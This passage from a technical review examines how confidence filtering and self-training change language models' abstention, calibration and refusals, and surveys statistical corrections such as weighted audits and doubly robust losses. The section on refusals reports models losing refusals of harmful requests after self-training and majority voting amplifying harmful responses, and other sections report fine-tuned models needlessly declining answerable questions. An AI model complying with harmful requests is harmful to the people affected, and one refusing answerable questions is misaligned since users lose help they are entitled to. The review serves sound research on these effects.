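DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, two models fine-tuned for reasoning, abstained less than the models they started from, with an average drop of 24%. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training is supposed to help most. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the final answer was still definite. Preserving doubt in the reasoning may therefore not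 be enough to preserve abstention.

In more recent models, reasoning can have a related effect even without retraining. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 models, with reasoning switched on and off, on features of the video game Minecraft that its wiki documented only after a cut-off date. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and did not significantly raise it in any.

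Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item in question existed. For example, when asked about copper horse armour, one model said the game had no such item. Thakur and colleagues count these denials as failures because the model had no grounds for them, but the effect of reasoning changes if a denial counts as an abstention. When the models could consult the wiki, correct abstention was not significantly related to release date across all 27 models in the study, or to size among the 20 with open weights.

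### Training on reasoning without doubt

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when expressions of doubt disappear from the training data. They instructed five models to solve mathematics problems without expressing doubt, then trained each model on 800 correct solutions it had produced. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 24 correct answers to 13, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 15 to 9. The other three models also declined, but they had solved only four or five problems before this training, so chance could explain much of their decline.

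*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, tests whether training a model on 800 of its own solutions does harm even if they contain doubt. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced two sets of 800 correct solutions. It worked unaided for one set and could see a correct solution for the other. Seeing the solution made its reasoning shorter and more assured.

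| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unaided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Every solution in both sets was correct, so wrong answers cannot explain the gap. Length might explain part of it, since the unaided solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000. In a separate comparison on 100 problems, seeing the full solution reduced the number of doubt words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. The drop per 1,000 tokens was smaller, from about 14 to 5.

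In a further, more direct test of doubt, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward and penalised it each time it used one of ten doubt words. Its scores fell, though by less than when it learned from versions of itself that could see the solution. The penalty also shortened the responses, so the test does not completely separate the effect of doubt from the effect of length.

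Expressed doubt may help by prompting the model to check its work. When Kim and colleagues interrupted failed solutions and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% went on to reach the right answer. They did not insert it into successful solutions, where it might have done harm. When reasoning models raised doubts without a visible error, the reasoning they doubted was correct about three times in four.

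The loss of doubt can grow as training continues. In the self-distillation experiments, the model learned from a "teacher", a copy of itself that could see the solution. When the researchers gradually updated the teacher to match the model in training, the teacher also became more confident, and response length and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher.

Selecting for correctness alone does not always remove doubt. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a correctness reward slightly increased the number of doubt words in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's output, while its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 54.7% to 56.0%. Shorter, more assured reasoning can help on narrow tasks. Kim and colleagues report that self-distillation improved scores faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question.

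Both papers measured accuracy on problems that had answers. They are good evidence that removing doubt can damage reasoning on varied problems, but they did not test whether doing so makes a model less likely to abstain.

### From these pipelines to confidence filtering

These experiments mostly selected data by correctness or style, so they bear on confidence filtering only by analogy. Like those selection methods, confidence filtering leaves few examples in which abstaining is the right response. Its effect could be stronger because it keeps confident mistakes, which a correctness check removes. It could also be weaker, because a confidence filter can keep a confident "I don't know", which a correctness check rejects for not matching the reference answer.

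A controlled test would collect responses to a large pool of questions from a model that abstains on some of them. One copy of the model would train on the responses that pass a confidence filter, and another on a random subset of the same size. The researchers would then count each copy's abstentions on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a change measured on only one kind could mean either better judgement or a general shift in willingness to answer. No published experiment appears to have done this. Sumit and colleagues compared training on the more confident half of a model's answers with training on a random half, but they measured calibration and accuracy rather than abstention.

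### Dropping uncertain questions or relabelling them

A pipeline can keep questions that a model cannot answer and change their target to "I don't know", instead of dropping them. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, does this with the questions that the model gets wrong.

Liang, Zhai and Kang's experiment in *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives an idea of how much this choice matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning, in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. On those questions, the model earned 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. They also trained a version without any unanswerable questions.

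| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions | Abstentions on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with unanswerable questions | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The model almost stopped abstaining when it was trained without unanswerable questions. The missing examples may not be the only reason, because the reward for answerable questions deducted a point for every abstention. If this version kept the same reward, training penalised every abstention and never rewarded one.

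Which version is better depends on the mix of questions and how harmful errors are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. According to the table, the model trained with unanswerable questions would give about 93 fewer right answers but about 150 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If every question is answerable, this threshold rises to about 1.1 times.

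When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for unnecessary abstention, abstention rose from 68.1% to 82.4% on unanswerable questions and from 20.4% to 36.2% on answerable ones, and the share of right answers fell to 46.1%.

Relabelling by correctness is unreliable near the edge of a model's knowledge. A lucky guess makes an unknown question look known, and a formatting mistake can make a known one look unknown, so similar questions end up with contradictory targets. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) remove these borderline cases in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. A question's distance from the probe's decision boundary shows how clear the prediction is. Their method, GeoDe, keeps the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. Those on the "can answer"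 side keep their reference answer, and those on the other side get "I don't know".

They compared this quarter with two others of the same size, so the amount of training data cannot explain the differences. The score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right and how well it abstains on those it got wrong. Natural Questions is a set of real search-engine queries. These results are for Qwen3-8B:

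| Questions used for training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 | 60.0 |

Removing borderline cases helped in both versions of the comparison, and the probe improved on agreement with the reference answer across ten samples by only 1.4 to 1.6 points. But filtering more heavily, to keep only the farthest 6.25% of questions, lowered the TriviaQA score to 68.1.

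GeoDe is the closest existing work to a controlled test of confidence filtering. An ordinary confidence filter keeps only the questions the model answers confidently, but GeoDe keeps both the clearly known and the clearly unknown questions and drops those where it is unclear whether the model can answer. Its success therefore doesn't support dropping every question the model can't answer confidently.

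Another experiment by An and colleagues comes closer to showing the effect of such a filter. They kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied how many had a reference answer as the target; the rest had "I don't know". As the share of reference answers rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

R-Tuning needs reference answers to identify the questions a model gets wrong. Some related methods use the model's uncertainty instead, so a self-filtering pipeline could relabel the questions below its cut-off without reference answers. It would still train the model on confident mistakes, and it would also teach the model to abstain on contested questions that it often gets right. In the earlier voting example, the preferred answer was right 60% of the time, so by Chow's rule, abstaining on those questions is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least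 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

### Too much abstention

Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could have answered. Thakur and colleagues compared three models fine-tuned for abstention, including Abstain-R1, with the models they were based on. Each model received five passages from the Minecraft wiki with each question. All three fine-tuned models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, but they also attempted fewer answerable ones.

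Trust-Align 3B had a correct abstention rate of 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Missing information can explain only a small part of that, since the search had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions. When Thakur and colleagues plotted correct abstention against willingness to answer, the three models lay on or near the best trade-off that other models had achieved. Fine-tuning had made them more cautious without making them clearly better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

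GeoDe shows a similar trade-off on questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Without abstention training, Llama 3 8B answered 71.2% of these questions correctly and 28.8% incorrectly. With one version of GeoDe, it answered 51.5% correctly and 9.2% incorrectly, so it lost about one correct answer for every incorrect one it avoided.

### Training the model or adding a selector

A separate component can decide whether to abstain, which leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They gave the model a confidence threshold τ with each question and scored a right answer as 1 − τ, a wrong one as −τ and an abstention as 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is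 above τ.

The separate component, called a selector, is a copy of the model with a small set of additional weights. It was trained on four sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, with every answer marked right or wrong, and learned to predict these marks from the question and the answer. The selector thus learns from the wrong answers that self-training usually discards. At test time, the system outputs an answer only if the selector's calibrated probability exceeds the threshold.

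The comparison was with a filter based on the original model's P(True) score, calibrated on the same 500 questions. These are the TriviaQA results, averaged over two thresholds and converted to counts per 1,000 questions:

| Method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 202 | 156 | 46 |
| Learned selector | 309 | 264 | 45 |

The selector allowed over 100 more right answers with almost the same number of errors. It had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas the fine-tuned models in DeclineCraft had become more cautious. The improvement carried over only partly to a second dataset, NQ-Open, where the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question.

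The four versions of reinforcement learning that Terven and colleagues tried did not produce consistent gains. However, those runs used only 504 training questions, about a quarter as many as the selector had. The experiment shows that a selector can work well with limited resources, but not that it would beat reinforcement learning given equal resources.

### When refusals win the vote

A majority vote may favour refusals of harmful requests, so they can fare differently from abstentions. Refusals tend to resemble one another, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. If the pipeline counts all refusals as the same answer but each distinct way of complying as a separate one, a refusal can win even when the model usually complies.

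Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time and complies the other 60%, with a different answer each time. In a vote among eight samples, two refusals are enough to win, and the chance of getting at least two is about 89%. If refusals keep winning, their share grows from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, according to He and colleagues' formula for repeated majority voting with β = 1.

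Majority voting strengthens whichever response is already the most common, so it can also amplify harmful behaviour. Suppose another model refuses only 5% of the time and gives its most common harmful response 10% of the time. Over three rounds, that response grows to 69% and refusals shrink to 1.7%. Safe behaviour still has an advantage, because a refusal can become the most common response at a much lower overall rate than compliance can.

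This advantage depends on how the pipeline compares responses. If it sorts them into two groups, refusals and compliance, the model that complies 60% of the time would comply more and more often. A pipeline designed for mathematics might extract a final number from each response and discard any response without one, so refusals would never count in the vote.

Majority voting also doesn't separate appropriate refusals from needless ones. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one may draw refusals 40% of the time, and training would amplify those refusals in the same way. A higher refusal rate after majority-vote training could therefore mean better safety, more needless refusals, or both, so an evaluation needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

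### Refusals lost during self-training

Self-training can weaken refusals even when the training data isn't filtered by confidence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on tasks they had generated themselves. In Absolute Zero, one of the systems in the study, the model writes its own coding problems and is rewarded based on whether its solutions are correct, which is checked by running the code.

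This result shows that refusals can decline even when the training data seem unrelated to safety, but it cannot show that confidence filtering removes them. One plausible reason for the decline is that coding problems rarely call for a refusal, so training changes the model's parameters without rewarding refusals, much as training on solvable mathematics problems did not reward abstaining. If so, refusals could decline after training on coding solutions filtered by confidence even if the filter is not the cause, because randomly selected solutions could reduce them just as much. Researchers could test this explanation by adding harmful requests to the training data and rewarding the model for refusing them, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable problems.

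## Ways to correct the bias and what each assumes

Self-filtering can skew the mix of questions a model learns from, exaggerate its confidence, or fill its training data with wrong labels, and no single correction fixes all three. Label-free recalibration restores the overall level of confidence, training on unanswerable questions restores the model's tendency to abstain, and Heckman's correction handles selection that depends on an unrecorded variable. Most other corrections need true labels for at least some of the questions the filter drops.

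### A random audit of the whole pool

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. The model is confident about 700 of them and gets 95% of those right. It is uncertain about the other 300 and gets 60% right. The filter keeps only the 700, so a team that checks only kept answers will conclude that the model is right 95% of the time. Across the whole pool, the model gets 845 questions right (665 + 180), or 84.5%.

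The team can discover this by auditing a random tenth of each group, paying people for the true answers. On average, 66.5 of the 70 confident answers and 18 of the 30 uncertain ones will be right. Each audited question had a one in ten chance of selection, so it counts ten times, and the estimate is 10 × (66.5 + 18) = 845 right answers. This standard correction, called inverse-probability weighting, requires overlap, which means that every question has some chance of selection. The audit meets this requirement because it samples at random from both groups.

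A hundred labels leave some random error. The variance of the estimate is

0.7² × (0.95 × 0.05) / 70 + 0.3² × (0.60 × 0.40) / 30 ≈ 0.00105

which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 78% to 91%, wide but enough to rule out the 95% that the kept questions suggest. Four times as many labels would halve the error.

Questions don't need equal chances of being audited, as long as the team knows those chances. If it audits 50 questions from each group, it counts each confident question 14 times and each uncertain one 6 times, and the estimate is still 14 × 47.5 + 6 × 30 = 845 correct answers on average, or 84.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would average 77.5%. The standard error falls slightly, to 3.0 points, because the uncertain answers vary more and now get more of the labels.

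The method assumes very little about the model, and its estimate stays unbiased even if the model's confidence is worthless. The method does assume that the human answers are correct and that people answer every question they draw, including the unpleasant ones. Another limit is that an audit only measures the problem. The team can use the same weighted labels to choose a threshold or fit a temperature for the whole pool, but 30 labelled questions are far too few to teach a model what it missed on the other 270.

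### Using the model's predictions in the audit

The weighted audit ignores what the model predicts about the 900 questions nobody checked. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses those predictions and then corrects them with the audited labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a general version of the estimate:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ f(x) + (y − f(x)) × a / π(x) ]

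Here y is 1 if the model's answer to question x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and f(x) is the predicted chance that it is right. The variable a is 1 if the team audits the question and 0 otherwise, and π(x) is the chance of an audit. N is the size of the pool.

Suppose the model's confidence is 99% in the first group and 80% in the second, for an average of 93.3%. On average, the audit will show that this confidence exceeds the model's accuracy by 4 points in the first group and 20 in the second, or 8.8 points overall. Subtracting 8.8 points from 93.3% gives an estimate of 84.5%. The error in the predictions cancels out however large it is, and better predictions only make the estimate more precise.

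Auditing every question with the same chance gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. Active inference varies the chance to get more precision from the same number of labels. Its variance is

(1/N) × ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f(x))² × (1/π(x) − 1) ] )

The last part is large when a question with a large prediction error is unlikely to be audited. The best rule therefore makes π(x), the chance of auditing question x, proportional to the typical size of the error at x. That size is unknown, so Zrnic and Candès use the model's uncertainty instead. This directs human labeling toward the questions that a confidence filter would throw away.

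In the audit example, if the predictions are calibrated, the best choice of π lowers the standard error only from 3.3 points to 3.0. The reduction is larger when errors are concentrated in a small, recognisable part of the pool. In some of their experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods did.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied active inference to labels written by GPT-4o. They prompted the model to label each text and then give the probability that its label was correct. As human labels came in, they trained a small predictor to estimate the model's error from this probability, and used the predictions to choose which texts people should label next. They also added a number λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much the final estimate relies on the model's labels, and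 chose λ to minimise that estimate's error.

The table compares this method with uniform sampling and with treating GPT-4o's labels as human labels. A gain of 30% means that 500 human labels gave the same precision as 650 human labels used alone. Coverage is how often a 90% interval contained the value from the full human-labelled dataset.

| Quantity estimated | Gain with confidence-driven sampling | Gain with uniform sampling | Coverage with GPT-4o's labels alone |
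|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

With confidence-driven sampling, coverage was between 91% and 97%. The global warming task shows that judging pseudo-labels by their accuracy can mislead. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more closely on this task than on the others, yet the estimate based on its labels alone was in the wrong direction.

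The method does not guarantee conclusions at least as accurate as human labels alone would give, although the abstract says it does. Once the sampling probabilities are set, the choice of λ ensures that adding the model's labels does not make the estimate less accurate. But Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that badly chosen probabilities can still make the estimate worse than one from a plain random sample. The method also requires texts that represent the population of interest and full control over which of them people label.

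### When overconfidence makes the weights unstable

Bad sampling chances are a real risk for a self-filtered model because its own confidence sets them. Suppose a team audits 100 of the 1,000 questions in proportion to the model's stated doubt, which averages 15.5%, and the model is 99.9% confident on ten questions but gets all ten wrong. Each of the ten has a 0.065% chance of being audited and, if audited, would carry a weight of about 1,550.

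More than 99% of audits will miss all ten, which makes the estimated accuracy one point too high. An audit that includes one of them will lower the estimate by about 155 points. The average over many audits is still correct, but these ten questions alone contribute a standard error of 12 points.

Li, Zrnic and Candès found this instability in practice in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025). On survey data about a presidential candidate, active sampling gave a less precise estimate than uniform sampling when the predictor was trained on few examples. Sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence also often produced wide confidence intervals in three text-labelling tasks.

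Their remedy is to mix the active rule with uniform sampling. In the example, an even mix gives each of the ten questions a 5% chance of selection and a weight of about 20, which cuts the questions' contribution to the standard error from 12 points to 1.4. To choose the mix, Li and colleagues label an initial batch, use it to estimate where the model's errors are large, and pick the mix with the lowest estimated variance. Because the error estimate may be wrong, they plan for the worst error pattern within a set distance of it, which pushes the rule towards uniform sampling when the initial batch is small.

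In large samples, the result is at least as precise as with active or uniform sampling if the procedure finds the best mix. In the experiments, it was essentially never worse than either. A poor choice of the allowed distance can still leave the sampling too close to uniform or too far from it.

Mixing does not solve the problem when confident mistakes are very rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) developed a version that chooses each new item to label from all those still unlabelled and updates the predictor after every label. In one of their eight datasets, only 223 of 142,404 card transactions were fraudulent, and the initial predictor gave 39 of the fraudulent ones a fraud probability below 1%.

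When 2.5% of the transactions were labeled, the new method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the older sequential form of active inference and 92.1% for uniform sampling. Both active methods already devoted half of their sampling to a uniform rule, but this guaranteed each of the 39 hidden frauds only about a 1.25% chance of selection, so an audit could miss all of them up to 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that such audits underestimate both the fraud rate and the uncertainty of their estimates. A small audit of a self-filtered model could fail in the same way if the model's worst mistakes are few and confident.

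### Doubly robust self-training

An audit estimates a quantity, while Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training loss. Suppose there are m unlabelled examples and n with true labels y. A teacher model supplies a pseudo-label ŷ for every example, and ℓ is the loss. Ordinary self-training minimises

(1/(m+n)) × [ Σ over unlabelled ℓ(x, ŷ) + Σ over labelled ℓ(x, y) ]

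The same loss can be written as three terms by using pseudo-labels everywhere and then replacing them where true labels exist:

(1/(m+n)) Σ over all ℓ(x, ŷ) − (1/(m+n)) Σ over labelled ℓ(x, ŷ) + (1/(m+n)) Σ over labelled ℓ(x, y)

The last two terms measure how much the pseudo-labels distort the loss, but only on the labelled examples. Dividing by m + n makes this correction too small for the whole pool. The doubly robust loss divides the last two terms by n instead:

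(1/(m+n)) Σ over all ℓ(x, ŷ) − (1/n) Σ over labelled ℓ(x, ŷ) + (1/n) Σ over labelled ℓ(x, y)

If the labelled examples are a random sample of the pool, the first two terms cancel on average, which leaves the loss on true labels. If the pseudo-labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel instead, and the model learns from all m + n examples.

Suppose a model is trained on 900 unlabelled and 100 labelled examples to estimate how common a class is. The teacher assigns the class to 60% of examples, but the true share is 50%. Ordinary self-training gives an estimate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%. The doubly robust loss starts from 60% and subtracts the 10-point excess measured on the labelled examples, which gives 50%.

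The loss protects against wrong pseudo-labels, including confident ones, but not against a labelled set that leaves out the hard cases. If people labelled only questions above the model's confidence cut-off, the correction would reflect only errors above it. Zhu and colleagues give a weighted version for labelled data that differ from the pool, but the ratio they state is inverted, so a question twice as common in the pool as among the labelled examples gets half the weight instead of double. Even the right weights cannot help with questions with no labelled counterpart. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher was not trained on the same labels, so a team with one labelled set has to split it.

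Training a neural network on this loss proved unstable. One likely reason is the minus sign, which lets the model lower the second term without limit by pushing the probability of a wrong pseudo-label on a labelled example toward zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore started training with pseudo-labels alone and gradually increased the correction, reaching full strength at the end.

On a set of 100 image classes, this raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over ordinary self-training when 20% of the images had labels. Elsewhere the effect was smaller:

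| Task and share of labels | True labels only | Ordinary self-training | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller image set, 20% | 12.3 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Smaller image set, 80% | 27.4 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Smaller image set, 100% | 31.1 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| Detecting objects around a car, 1/16 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Detecting objects around a car, 1/4 | 25.7 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The table reports accuracy for images and average precision for detected objects, both in percent. When every image has a true label, all three formulas reduce to the same loss, yet two of the methods scored about three points higher than the first. Some other difference in the training procedure must explain that gap, and may also explain some of the gains in the other rows.

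### When labels are missing by class

Hu and colleagues built their doubly robust estimator for labels that are missing not at random (MNAR), as when people tag more Chihuahuas than turtles. They assume that whether an image has a label depends only on its class. The labelled turtle images are then a random sample of all turtle images, even though turtles are underrepresented among the labelled images.

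The first part of the method changes how the model learns from human labels. Instead of maximising the log-probability of the label given the image, log P(y | x), it maximises

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

where P(y) is the average probability that the model gives to the class, updated as training proceeds. This stops the model from scoring well just by favouring popular classes.

The second part lowers the confidence threshold for rare classes:

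threshold for class c = τ × ( P(c) / P(most common class) )^β

With τ = 0.95 and β = 0.5, a class whose average probability is a tenth of the top class's gets a threshold of 0.30. This lower threshold is safe only if the model is usually right when it predicts a rare class, as it was in the experiment.

A third term joins the two parts into a doubly robust estimator, which in theory stays unbiased if either the selection probabilities or the pseudo-labels are correct. The method's stand-in for the selection probability weakens that claim because, unlike a probability, it can be negative. It equals log P(y | x) divided by the difference above, which is about −0.05 when P(y | x) = 0.9 and P(y) = 0.1. The experiments support the method better than the theory does.

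In one of them, the most popular CIFAR-10 class had 50 labels and the rarest had one:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 65.6% |
| FixMatch, human labels weighted by class counts | 66.0% |
| Adjusted learning from human labels only | 89.5% |
| Class-specific thresholds only | 88.2% |
| Both, simply added | 89.5% |
| Both, in the doubly robust estimator | 93.8% |

Either part alone gives most of the improvement. Across ten settings on four datasets, the doubly robust combination changed accuracy by −0.1 to +4.3 points compared with adding the parts. It also did little harm where there was no bias to remove. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels spread evenly across the classes, it reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for FixMatch.

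Class-specific thresholds help with self-filtering when the model is unsure because a class had few labels. A confidence filter also removes difficult examples within each class, such as a turtle half hidden by weeds. Class-specific thresholds do not correct this, because selection within a class still depends on the image.

### Softer filters

A pipeline can also keep every confident question and a random sample of the uncertain ones, say a fifth, and count each sampled question five times. In the audit example, this keeps 60 of the 300 uncertain questions with a total weight of 300, which restores the original mix of questions without human labelling.

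However, about 24 of those 60 pseudo-labels are wrong, and weighting makes them count as 120. The weighted error rate in the training data rises from 5% to 15.5%, the same as without a filter. Softening the filter therefore removes the benefit of filtering along with the skew, unless the uncertain questions get better labels than the model's own best guess.

Soft labels reduce the harm from including low-confidence questions if the model is calibrated, because they keep the model's uncertainty instead of treating one answer as certain. An overconfident model's soft labels would preserve its overconfidence.

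A softened filter on individual answers still needs weighting to correct the bias. In the logistic example, a pipeline kept each sampled answer with a probability equal to the model's own probability for it, and the learned slope doubled. Every answer had some chance of being kept, so weighting each kept answer by one over that chance restores the original slope. But an answer with a probability of 0.1% would get a weight of 1,000, which brings back the instability that Li and colleagues found.

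### What a threshold does to a later analysis

People often use pseudo-labels in later analysis as well as in training. A health service might use a model to decide which patients have a condition and then estimate how the condition affects income. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) derives how much a confidence threshold biases such an estimate.

Suppose the calibrated probability of having the condition is 80% for half the patients and 20% for the other half. A threshold of 50% labels the first half as ill and the second half as healthy. If the condition truly lowers income by $10,000, comparing the average incomes of the two halves gives an estimate of only (0.8 − 0.2) × $10,000 = $6,000, because each half contains people with the wrong label.

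Kurbucz calls this fraction the attenuation factor, κ. In general, the analysis also controls for other variables, such as age. Let r_soft be the part of the probability that those variables don't predict, and r_hard the corresponding part of the hard label. Then

κ = E[ r_hard × r_soft ] / E[ r_hard² ]

An analyst can compute κ from unlabelled data before running the regression. In a simulation with a true effect of 1, the formula gave 0.248 at a threshold of 0.5, and the estimates averaged 0.251. At a threshold of 0.9, the formula gave 0.172 and the estimates averaged 0.148. Using hard labels therefore shrank the estimated effect by about 75% at the lower threshold and about 85% at the higher one.

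The diagnostic also uses V*, the variance of the probability that remains after accounting for the control variables. If V* is zero, the model's probability contains nothing beyond the controls and no effect can be estimated from it. The procedure has three outcomes:

- If V* is so small that an estimate from the probabilities would be less precise than one from the labelled cases alone, use the labelled cases.
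- If κ is far from 1 at every threshold, use the probabilities themselves.
- If κ is close to 1, either works, though Kurbucz prefers the probabilities.

Keeping only confident cases, as FixMatch does, reduces the attenuation but leaves less data. In a simulation with 3,000 cases, the mean squared error fell from 0.454 at a threshold of 0.55 to 0.076 at 0.75, then rose to 21.9 at 0.95, where only 57 cases remained. Using the probabilities directly gave an error of 0.048. The figures don't support Kurbucz's claim that the formula for this type of filter predicts the bias well at moderate thresholds. At 0.75, the formula implies a squared bias of about 0.23, but the simulated value was 0.001. At 0.85, it implies 0.13, but the simulated value was 0.78.

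The probabilities did worst in a test on census records, which estimated how many more years of education people with high incomes have, controlling for age, sex and working hours. With 2,000 labelled people, the mean squared error was 0.02 using the labelled cases alone, 0.05 using hard labels and 1.47 using the probabilities. Kurbucz attributes the last figure to the difficulty of estimating how the controls relate to the other variables. Another explanation seems at least as likely. The model predicted income partly from occupation, which is related to education whatever a person earns, and the derivation assumes that the model's probability has no such separate link to the outcome, here years of education. The bias also grew as the number of labels rose, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of data.

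The method also requires the probabilities to be calibrated at every value of the control variables, not just on average. In the simulated setting, probabilities that were off by up to 5 points could bias the estimate by as much as 47% of the true effect. Kurbucz considers only one round of pseudo-labelling, and the drift that builds up over repeated rounds would make the calibration requirement harder to meet.

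### Filters with an error limit

Conventional thresholds such as 0.95 don't correspond to any particular error rate when the model is overconfident. In *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method that learns both the confidence score and the threshold, with an adjustable tolerance for error in the pseudo-labels. A lower tolerance gives fewer but cleaner labels. They report significant improvements in accuracy and training efficiency when they add the method to existing semi-supervised learning methods.

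Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, attach a statistical guarantee to the filter. They trained a small language model to read the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and judge whether the attempt succeeded. Attempts that score below a threshold automatically count as failures. The threshold must keep the error rate among these automatic decisions at or below a set limit, usually 10%, with 95% confidence.

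The standard calculation treats attempts as independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. On one dataset with eight attempts per task and an error budget of 20%, the calculation allowed the model to decide 98% of cases. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly redrew the set of tasks, the error rate exceeded the budget 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5%. Their own procedure redraws whole tasks when it tests each threshold. A pipeline that samples 32 answers to every question and treats them as independent would have the same problem as the standard calculation.

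They then used the filter for self-training. The judge labelled new attempts as failures wherever it met the 10% budget, and trained on those labels. In six sets of labels collected this way, between 0% and 4.1% of the labels were wrong. Where the judge was too weak to meet the budget, the procedure collected no labels. The procedure still needs human labels to set the threshold, even when it needs none for training.

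Clean labels did not guarantee a better judge. The table shows the share of test cases that the judge could decide within the budget:

| Dataset | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which agents use tools | 29.3% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Tasks on live websites | 57.5% | 58.5% | 46.5% |

In a second harvest on the website tasks, only 2.4% of the labels were wrong, well within the budget, but the judge got much worse. Gan and colleagues explain that the budget limits how many labels are wrong, not how skewed the selection is. Every harvested example was a failure, and a second pass over a small pool made the imbalance worse. They ran each configuration once, and the website test set had 200 cases. The first-round gain there was only two cases, but the later loss of 24 is harder to attribute to chance.

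A certified error rate on kept cases also gives no information about errors on the dropped cases. In the audit example, the 700 kept questions have an error rate of 5%, which would satisfy a 10% limit. Overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 66.5%, if the model were wrong on all 300 dropped questions, to 96.5%, if it were right on all of them. Recalibration would not narrow this range. It also would not change which cases the filter can certify, because the procedure depends only on how the scores rank.

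### Separate samples for selection and training

Voting among sampled answers creates a bias that a pipeline can remove without labeled data. In the earlier example, the model gave answer A a probability of only 60%, but chance variation in the votes among eight samples raised A's share of the training labels to 93%.

The remedy is to use the eight samples only to decide whether to keep the question, then discard them and draw new ones for training. For a given question, the new answers are independent of the old ones, so A appears on 60% of the labels, its original share. Chance variation in the old samples can still affect which questions are kept, but not their labels. Zrnic and Candès recommend a similar separation when estimating a predictor's errors, since errors on its own training data look too small.

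This correction requires adding the new answers to the training set as they are. If the pipeline instead takes a majority vote over nine new answers, A wins 73% of the time, which sharpens the distribution again. Majority voting improves a model by making its preferred answer more common, so training on plain new samples removes the false confidence but also gives up that improvement.

Fresh samples cannot correct a wrong majority either. If A is wrong, 60% of the new labels are still A, so the pipeline needs an outside check, such as a human label or a tool.

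### The corrections compared

| Correction | Fault it repairs | True labels needed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted random audit | Accuracy measured only on kept questions | About 100 for a standard error of 3 points | Measures the fault without changing the model |
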